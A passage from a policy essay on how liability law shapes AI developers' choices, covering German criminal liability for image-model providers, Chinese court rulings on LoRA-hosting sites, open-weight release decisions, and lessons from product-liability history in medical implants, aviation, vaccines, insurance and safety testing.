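Individual researchers may also face criminal charges. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) had two prosecutors and two legal scholars apply German law to image models that people use to make sexual images of children. The user would be the main offender. The person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding the crime, but only if they acted intentionally, which can include knowingly accepting the risk.

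Up-to-date safeguards would make a charge unlikely. For downloadable models, however, the safeguards must be up to date at the time of download, not publication. A researcher who posted a model in 2024 with that year's best protections could fall short if someone downloaded it in 2026. Many scientific archives make this problem worse by keeping files permanently and not letting authors change them. A license that forbids such images doesn't provide immunity, and a prosecutor could even use it to show that the researcher foresaw the abuse. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore advise developers to host their models where possible.

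The researchers knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI, and other lawyers may read German law differently. But they point to a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the internet service to reach sexual images of children. A higher court later overturned the verdict. A small risk of prison may deter a researcher more than a larger risk of damages that an employer would pay.

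After a developer loses control of its weights, websites that host models can still remove dangerous versions. The Hangzhou Internet Court considered one such site's duties in a September 2024 ruling about the superhero Ultraman. Users of the site had trained and shared small add-on files (LoRAs) that made image models draw the character reliably. The site argued that it only combined open-source models uploaded by others and deserved a safe harbor.

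Hogan Lovells explains that the court refused because the site earned membership fees, promoted Ultraman files on its homepage and had no clearly visible way to complain. The site also began blocking the material only after the owner of the Chinese rights sued. The court held it liable for contributing to copyright infringement and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of what the owner had asked for. An appeal court upheld the ruling that December.

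A Shanghai court reached the opposite result in November 2025, in a case about Medusa, a character from the series *Battle Through the Heavens*. It ordered the user who had trained the add-on to pay 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). The site owed nothing because it had a complaint system and copyright rules for its users, and no evidence showed it was at fault, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026*.

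Both results fit a negligence rule for the website, and neither holds the developer of the underlying open model liable for what users added to it. This approach works well for a famous character that a moderator can recognize. It would work less well for a model that someone has secretly trained to find software flaws, and not at all for copies that people share privately.

### What developers have published

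Many opponents of SB 1047 predicted that liability would discourage open releases, but nobody has been able to test this directly. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the ARCH Act is only a model bill, and the new EU directive had not begun to apply by early December 2026.

China has strict rules for AI and also produces most of the capable open-weight models. Its content rules apply only to public services in mainland China, not to a company that just posts weights for developers abroad. A company that builds a public chatbot in China on those weights has to follow the rules itself. China's experience suggests that strict duties on hosted services don't stop companies from publishing weights, but it provides little evidence about how they would respond to a law that made them pay for what other people do with the weights.

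Chinese companies have other reasons to publish their models. The Manhattan Institute thinks users choose Chinese models largely for their price. Foreign customers who don't want to send data to China can run the models on their own computers. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, so they may reach more users by letting others host the models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that publishing models helps attract talented staff.

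American companies also have reasons unrelated to lawsuits for keeping their models closed. The Manhattan Institute says that the leading labs withhold even their older models partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to copy a better one. Liability has not stopped every release. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, the company fine-tuned a version for biology and hacking to test how dangerous a hostile user could make it, and concluded that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk.

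Legal risk seems to affect where companies offer their models. Meta's license for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Meta had earlier said it would withhold such models there because European regulation was unpredictable. The Chinese company Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from licenses for some of its Hunyuan models. These restrictions concerned regulation more broadly, especially of personal data, so they are only indirect evidence about liability. They suggest that a company facing strict liability in one place might exclude that place before it stopped publishing altogether, though the files would still be easy to copy across borders.

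Developers can also make a model less dangerous before they publish it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

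Removing knowledge is harder to reverse than training a model to refuse. In a 2025 experiment, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. They could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

Under negligence, Moonshot could use the filtering as evidence of care, though a victim might argue that a model scoring 81% was still too dangerous to publish. Under the ARCH Act, filtering would help Moonshot only by making a catastrophe less likely. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders, who use the same skills to find and fix flaws. A company that hosts its model can keep those skills and offer them to vetted security teams, but a company that publishes its weights has to give the same model to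 everyone.

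## Whether liability pays for safety engineering or discourages investment

Moonshot's filtering was meant mainly to protect people who will never pay the company, but it took work and the model lost some useful ability as a result. A company that has to pay for injuries has more reason to do this kind of safety engineering, but it may also cut its research or leave the riskiest markets. AI liability law is too new to show which effect is stronger, so the best evidence comes from older industries.

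### More liability, more research, up to a point

In the 1980s, large American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally spent more on research. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, estimated that at the average liability cost in their sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%. A company with steady sales would spend $115 million on research instead of $100 million. At very high liability costs, liability reduced research spending. Liability affected research on products more than research on manufacturing processes, which fits the growing importance of lawsuits over product design.

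The comparison can't prove that liability caused the extra research, because inventive companies may simply attract more lawsuits. Viscusi later acknowledged in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that cause and effect are hard to separate. He also reported that industries with fast technological change had higher liability costs, which he blamed on courts' dislike of unfamiliar risks. Research spending is also a rough measure of safety, since a carmaker's research budget pays for faster engines as well as better brakes.

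Medical devices provide better evidence, because researchers can follow the same companies before, during and after a wave of lawsuits. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracked 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation over one type of device lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the company being sued was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device of that type. Competitors selling the same type also slowed down, but by less. The companies did not slow down in other product lines or file fewer patents, and the number of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended.

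Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones. Litigation therefore seems to have improved safety but caused delays. Part of the delay may come from legal advice. Lawyers tell companies to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit, because a redesign can look like an admission that the old product was defective.

AI companies replace their models every few months, so they are unlikely to wait seven years. But they can't separate their products as neatly as a device maker can, because the same model answers medical, legal and programming questions. A lawsuit over medical advice could delay the whole model or lead to a quick change in only its medical answers.

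### Five cents of plastic

Liability did wider damage when it reached a company that had only supplied a material. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in June 1990 after surgeons found that its implants were breaking apart and patients were losing bone. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant and had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the material. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit.

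DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In a survey for the device industry, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers. Many of the others required buyers to agree to cover their legal costs and to prove they could pay.

In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured the effect on other implants, such as heart valves and artificial joints. They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices.

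The loss of materials is the most likely explanation, because American companies' implant patenting fell even in comparison with that of foreign companies, which had better access to suppliers outside the United States. If patients had become afraid of all implants, or implant makers had feared lawsuits against themselves, foreign companies would have been affected too. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not subtract the benefit of avoiding implants that would have failed.

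The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build on, is in a position similar to DuPont's. It may license the same model to thousands of small firms, including some that couldn't pay for the injuries their products cause. Suppose the developer earns two cents each time the model answers a question about drug doses. At DuPont's average cost per lawsuit, legal costs would consume all of that revenue if one answer in three million led to a lawsuit, even if the developer won every case. It could stop serving medical start-ups and keep its customers in advertising and games.

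The lawsuits had no significant effect on suppliers' own patents for plastics, even at DuPont. Anyone who looked only at the largest AI developers' research budgets could therefore miss most of the harm to innovation, which would occur at the companies that build on their models.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. DuPont sold a raw material and left medical judgments to the implant makers, but a model's provider trains it to answer medical questions and often sells a medical product of its own. Implants were also a tiny market for the plastics suppliers, while a large share of ChatGPT's users ask about their health, so a large provider is more likely to drop a small, risky use than to leave medicine altogether. Many implant makers had no other source for their materials, but some start-ups could switch to open-weight models.

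In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo treat this as an illustration rather than a precise estimate. A similar AI law could protect a developer that only licenses its model to a hospital app, but not one that runs a medical chatbot itself. Such a law would work badly if the licensed model gave the wrong dose, because the error would come from the developer's own work.

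### What happened when liability ended

Makers of small airplanes, like open-weight developers, could face lawsuits over products they no longer controlled. Many planes built in the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. American sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, though liability was not the only cause.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over planes that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. People injured on the ground could still sue. Production rose again after the law passed, and Cessna returned to the market.

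Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law's 18-year limit on manufacturer liability to study pilots and owners. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane that left the factory 18 years ago, so any change in accidents at that age probably comes from the people who fly and maintain it. They followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. The published study found that ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, as Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired old planes and flew less at night, and pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

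Some of that safety came from less flying, which is a loss to people who wanted to fly. The study also provides little evidence about new planes, because it holds the manufacturer's design constant. A manufacturer that knows its liability will end after 18 years might spend less on parts that last for 30.

The ARCH Act's five-year limit for published weights would similarly free developers from claims over old copies. But pilots are trained, and they risk their own lives when they fly a badly maintained plane. A father who asks a model about his child's medicine dose can't inspect the model, and the child bears the risk. Moving liability to users makes more sense for professional programmers, who can test the code a model gives them.

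Before 1986, courts could hold vaccine makers strictly liable for injuries. The industry blamed this liability for rising prices and for companies giving up childhood vaccines, according to *The National Childhood Vaccine Act*. Congress then shifted most of the burden from manufacturers to a public fund that compensates victims. Philipson, Sun and Goldman found in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that the program lowered prices without affecting vaccine safety.

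They attribute this to the Food and Drug Administration, which already required vaccine makers to meet safety standards. Without such a regulator, they argue, less liability might leave society worse off. That makes the vaccine program a poor precedent for Illinois's SB 3444, which would have shielded AI developers without setting a minimum level of safety or creating a fund for victims.

The effect on new vaccines is less clear. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* found that policies encouraging the use of existing vaccines were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials for new ones. But these policies included Medicare coverage for flu shots, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of liability. An earlier version, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, found no response in patents or preclinical trials. Companies seem to have tested vaccines that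 were already in development rather than invented new kinds.

### Investors and the Cablevision ruling

A court can also affect investment by deciding who is liable. In 2006, the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that stored customers' programs on its own servers instead of in their homes. Television companies sued for copyright infringement and won, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in August 2008. Investors saw the ruling as good news for cloud computing, because many start-ups also stored copies of customers' music and films.

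In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud*, Lerner (2017) compared venture investment in the United States with that in the EU, where the ruling did not apply. Average investment in American cloud companies rose by 41%, from $131.0 million to $184.7 million per quarter. In the EU it rose by 27%, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million. Lerner estimated that the ruling brought American companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years.

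The simple averages suggest a much smaller effect. If American investment had grown at the European rate, it would have been about $180 million lower over those ten quarters. Lerner's larger estimates come mainly from statistical models of cloud companies' share of all venture investment, which he used because total investment varies so much. The European market was also so small that a single deal could change its growth rate.

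The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, paid for the research and describes the result as evidence that legal certainty attracts investment. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015), another paper on the ruling, had additional funding from Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse. It found that venture investment in French and German cloud companies fell relative to the rest of the EU after courts in those countries ruled against similar services. Those rulings also gave investors certainty, so which way the courts ruled seems to have mattered as well as how clear the law was.

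Lerner and Rafert did not estimate the net benefit to society, which would have to account for any drop in investment by film studios and other copyright owners. Their studies measure investment in start-ups, not spending on safety. An AI safe harbor could have a similar effect on investors without making any model less dangerous.

### Which safety work liability rewards

Liability works best for safety features that prevent frequent, traceable injuries. It also rewards spending that only helps a company avoid paying.

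| Spending | Does liability reward it? |
|---|---|
| Looking up doses in a drug database | Yes, because wrong doses recur and a chat log can prove them |
| Spotting repeated danger signs in a long chat | Often, though a family may struggle to prove that stepping in would have helped |
| Protecting a model's weights from thieves | Weakly, because victims may never learn which model an attacker used |
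| Studying whether a model could escape human control | Weakly, because the disaster may never happen or may cost more than the company owns |
| Adding disclaimers | Often, even if users ignore them |
| Defending lawsuits | Yes, even though it prevents no injuries directly |

A disclaimer can even replace a real safeguard. Suppose a paid medical chatbot causes an average of 50 cents of harm per answer, and its provider is strictly liable. A safeguard that costs 30 cents per answer would prevent 99% of the harm and save the provider 49.5 cents in liability, so the provider buys it. Now suppose a free disclaimer persuades courts to reject half of all claims. The safeguard would then save the provider less than 25 cents, which is less than it costs, so the provider would do better without it. The disclaimer would prevent no injuries, and victims would recover half as much for the harm they suffer.

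Some warnings do prevent injuries, such as one telling parents to check their child's weight. Legal departments can also help. Ramakrishnan points out that under a negligence rule, a company's top lawyer can tell executives that better testing would help protect the company in court. Under strict liability, the lawyer would have to argue that testing will reduce injuries, and executives may trust engineers more on that.

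AI companies generally don't publish how much they spend on safety and on legal defense. Their product changes are easier to see. OpenAI's parental controls followed a lawsuit, for example, but outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI spent on engineering because of it.

Large lawsuits can also make a struggling company less careful. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused a disaster and expects the judgment to bankrupt it. While the case continues, the developer might rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. It would have little left to lose if the new model caused another disaster.

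### What insurers exclude, price and require

Insurance could replace the risk of a rare, very large liability payout with a regular premium that falls when a company becomes safer. So far, many insurers have tried to limit their exposure to AI instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. With the broadest one, a business's general liability policy no longer covers injuries, property damage or defamation arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an even broader exclusion for policies covering professionals and company directors.

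An insurance exclusion leaves the risk with the business that bought the policy. A wealthy company has more reason to prevent injuries, because it will pay for them itself. A small company may go bankrupt, or give up the AI product because its customers insist on insurance.

Other insurers sell separate AI cover. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering policies that pay for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla tests the tool first. If a chatbot answered correctly 95% of the time in the test but later only 85% of the time, the policy might pay. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard.

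These requirements could improve safety if insurers reward companies for meeting them. An insurer that charges every medical chatbot company the same premium gives none of them a financial reason to add a drug database.

AI liability insurance is hard to price because there are few past claims and many losses may occur at the same time. If 10,000 pharmacies make unrelated mistakes, an insurer can predict the yearly total fairly well. But if they all use the same model, one bad update could injure patients at every pharmacy in the same week.

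Model developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 600 injuries like those in the dosing example, which is how many 600 million answers would cause without the database check.

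Insurers might eventually ask AI companies for the kind of evidence they use to assess nuclear operators. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues describe research showing that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly look at how nuclear operators manage risks, not just whether they meet minimum rules. Lawyers, judges and insurers told the researchers that good records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. This gives companies a reason to document their safety work, but only if outsiders can judge the records and reward good work.

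### When a safety test becomes evidence

Ramakrishnan worries that liability could discourage developers from investigating dangers, because an investigation may create evidence for victims that would not exist if the company had never looked. The records can show that the model causes a certain kind of harm, which a victim might not otherwise be able to prove. They can also show that the company knew about the danger, which may lead a jury to award punitive damages.

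Fear of bad publicity discourages companies from investigating the dangers of their products, even without lawsuits. In industries such as drugs and cars, regulators counter this by requiring tests or reports. Ramakrishnan thinks AI has no comparable system, although California now requires large developers to report serious incidents. The problem is especially serious for AI because developers have most of the expertise and the best access to their models, so nobody else may be able to investigate a new danger if they don't.

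Suppose a provider is deciding whether to investigate why its chatbot causes injuries. The chatbot will cause 100 injuries costing $1 million each, and every victim will sue. A $1 million study would find the cause, but its records would raise the share of negligence cases that victims win from 20% to 80%.

| Rule | Provider's cost without the study | With the study, if half the injuries are preventable | With the study, if 90% are preventable |
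|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $20 million | $41 million | $9 million |
| Strict liability | $100 million | $51 million | $11 million |
| Strict liability, with doubled awards when records prove knowledge | $100 million | $101 million | $21 million |

If the provider can prevent 90% of the injuries, the study saves it money under every rule. But if it can prevent only half, the study more than doubles the provider's costs under negligence, even though 50 people avoid injury. Providers therefore have the strongest incentive to stay ignorant of dangers that nobody knows how to fix, which include many of the worst risks from advanced AI.

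Car companies' experience supports part of the argument. Viscusi describes how Ford calculated that moving a fuel tank to reduce burns would cost more than it was worth, and how juries later punished the company for making that calculation. In another case, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler, which had analyzed the risk of a minivan's door latch and decided against a change costing 50 cents per vehicle. An appeals court threw out that award. In Viscusi's experiments, mock juries also punished companies for such calculations, even when the companies valued lives as highly as the government's safety agency did.

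These cases involved companies that studied a danger and then chose not to fix it. A company that tests its model and acts on the results can use the same records to show that it took care. In October 2025, two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations showing clear signs of possible suicidal planning. OpenAI published the figure while announcing improvements to the model's answers, which fits the pattern in the table. Lawsuits don't stop every disclosure, but nobody can count the studies that companies decided not to start.

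### Removing the reward for ignorance

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove what the company knew, so its records are less damaging to its defense. In the example, strict liability makes the study worthwhile even if it prevents only half the injuries. Ramakrishnan accepts part of this reply, but notes that what the company knew would still affect punitive damages and the size of pain-and-suffering awards. The last row of the table shows how doubled awards can cancel the benefit. A legislature could abolish punitive damages, but it would then lose a way to deter companies whose victims often fail to sue.

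Strict liability can also make evidence of causation more damaging to a company, since a victim who proves that a model caused the harm has little else to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing whether to publish its weights. A hosted service can keep logs that show which customer carried out a cyberattack. Victims of an attack using downloaded weights may never prove which model the attacker used, so a developer could reduce its liability by choosing the riskier release. Under negligence, a careless decision to publish could at least count against the developer.

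Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer should owe extra damages if it harmed someone without first taking reasonable steps to discover and disclose the problem. In the example, an expected penalty of more than $21 million would make the study worthwhile under negligence. He also suggests extra damages for companies that don't hire independent investigators, and personal liability for their executives after a catastrophe. But he doubts that any such change to liability would be enough, because a company could still expect to escape some lawsuits and might not survive the largest ones.

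He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, with outsiders checking the work. If every developer has to run a test, a company can't gain an advantage by skipping it. Mandatory testing works well for known dangers, such as wrong medicine doses, but less well for new ones, because a regulator can't specify a test for a problem nobody has thought of. A company could also meet the requirement with a weak test unless the outside checkers had enough access and expertise to object.

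Protected reporting could help with unexpected problems. American hospitals can already share certain analyses of medical errors with patient safety organizations without having to give them to people who sue, though the original medical records are not protected. In aviation, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports out of damages trials, but victims can still use other evidence from the crash.

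An AI law could follow the same approach by protecting a developer's analysis of why its model failed, while leaving chat logs and the original test results open to victims. Otherwise, a company could hide damaging documents by attaching them to a safety report. The findings should also reach the public in some form. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA kept reports of problems with about 100 types of medical device in an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo found that the availability of public reports substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. But the secrecy kept doctors and patients from using the reports to choose safer devices.
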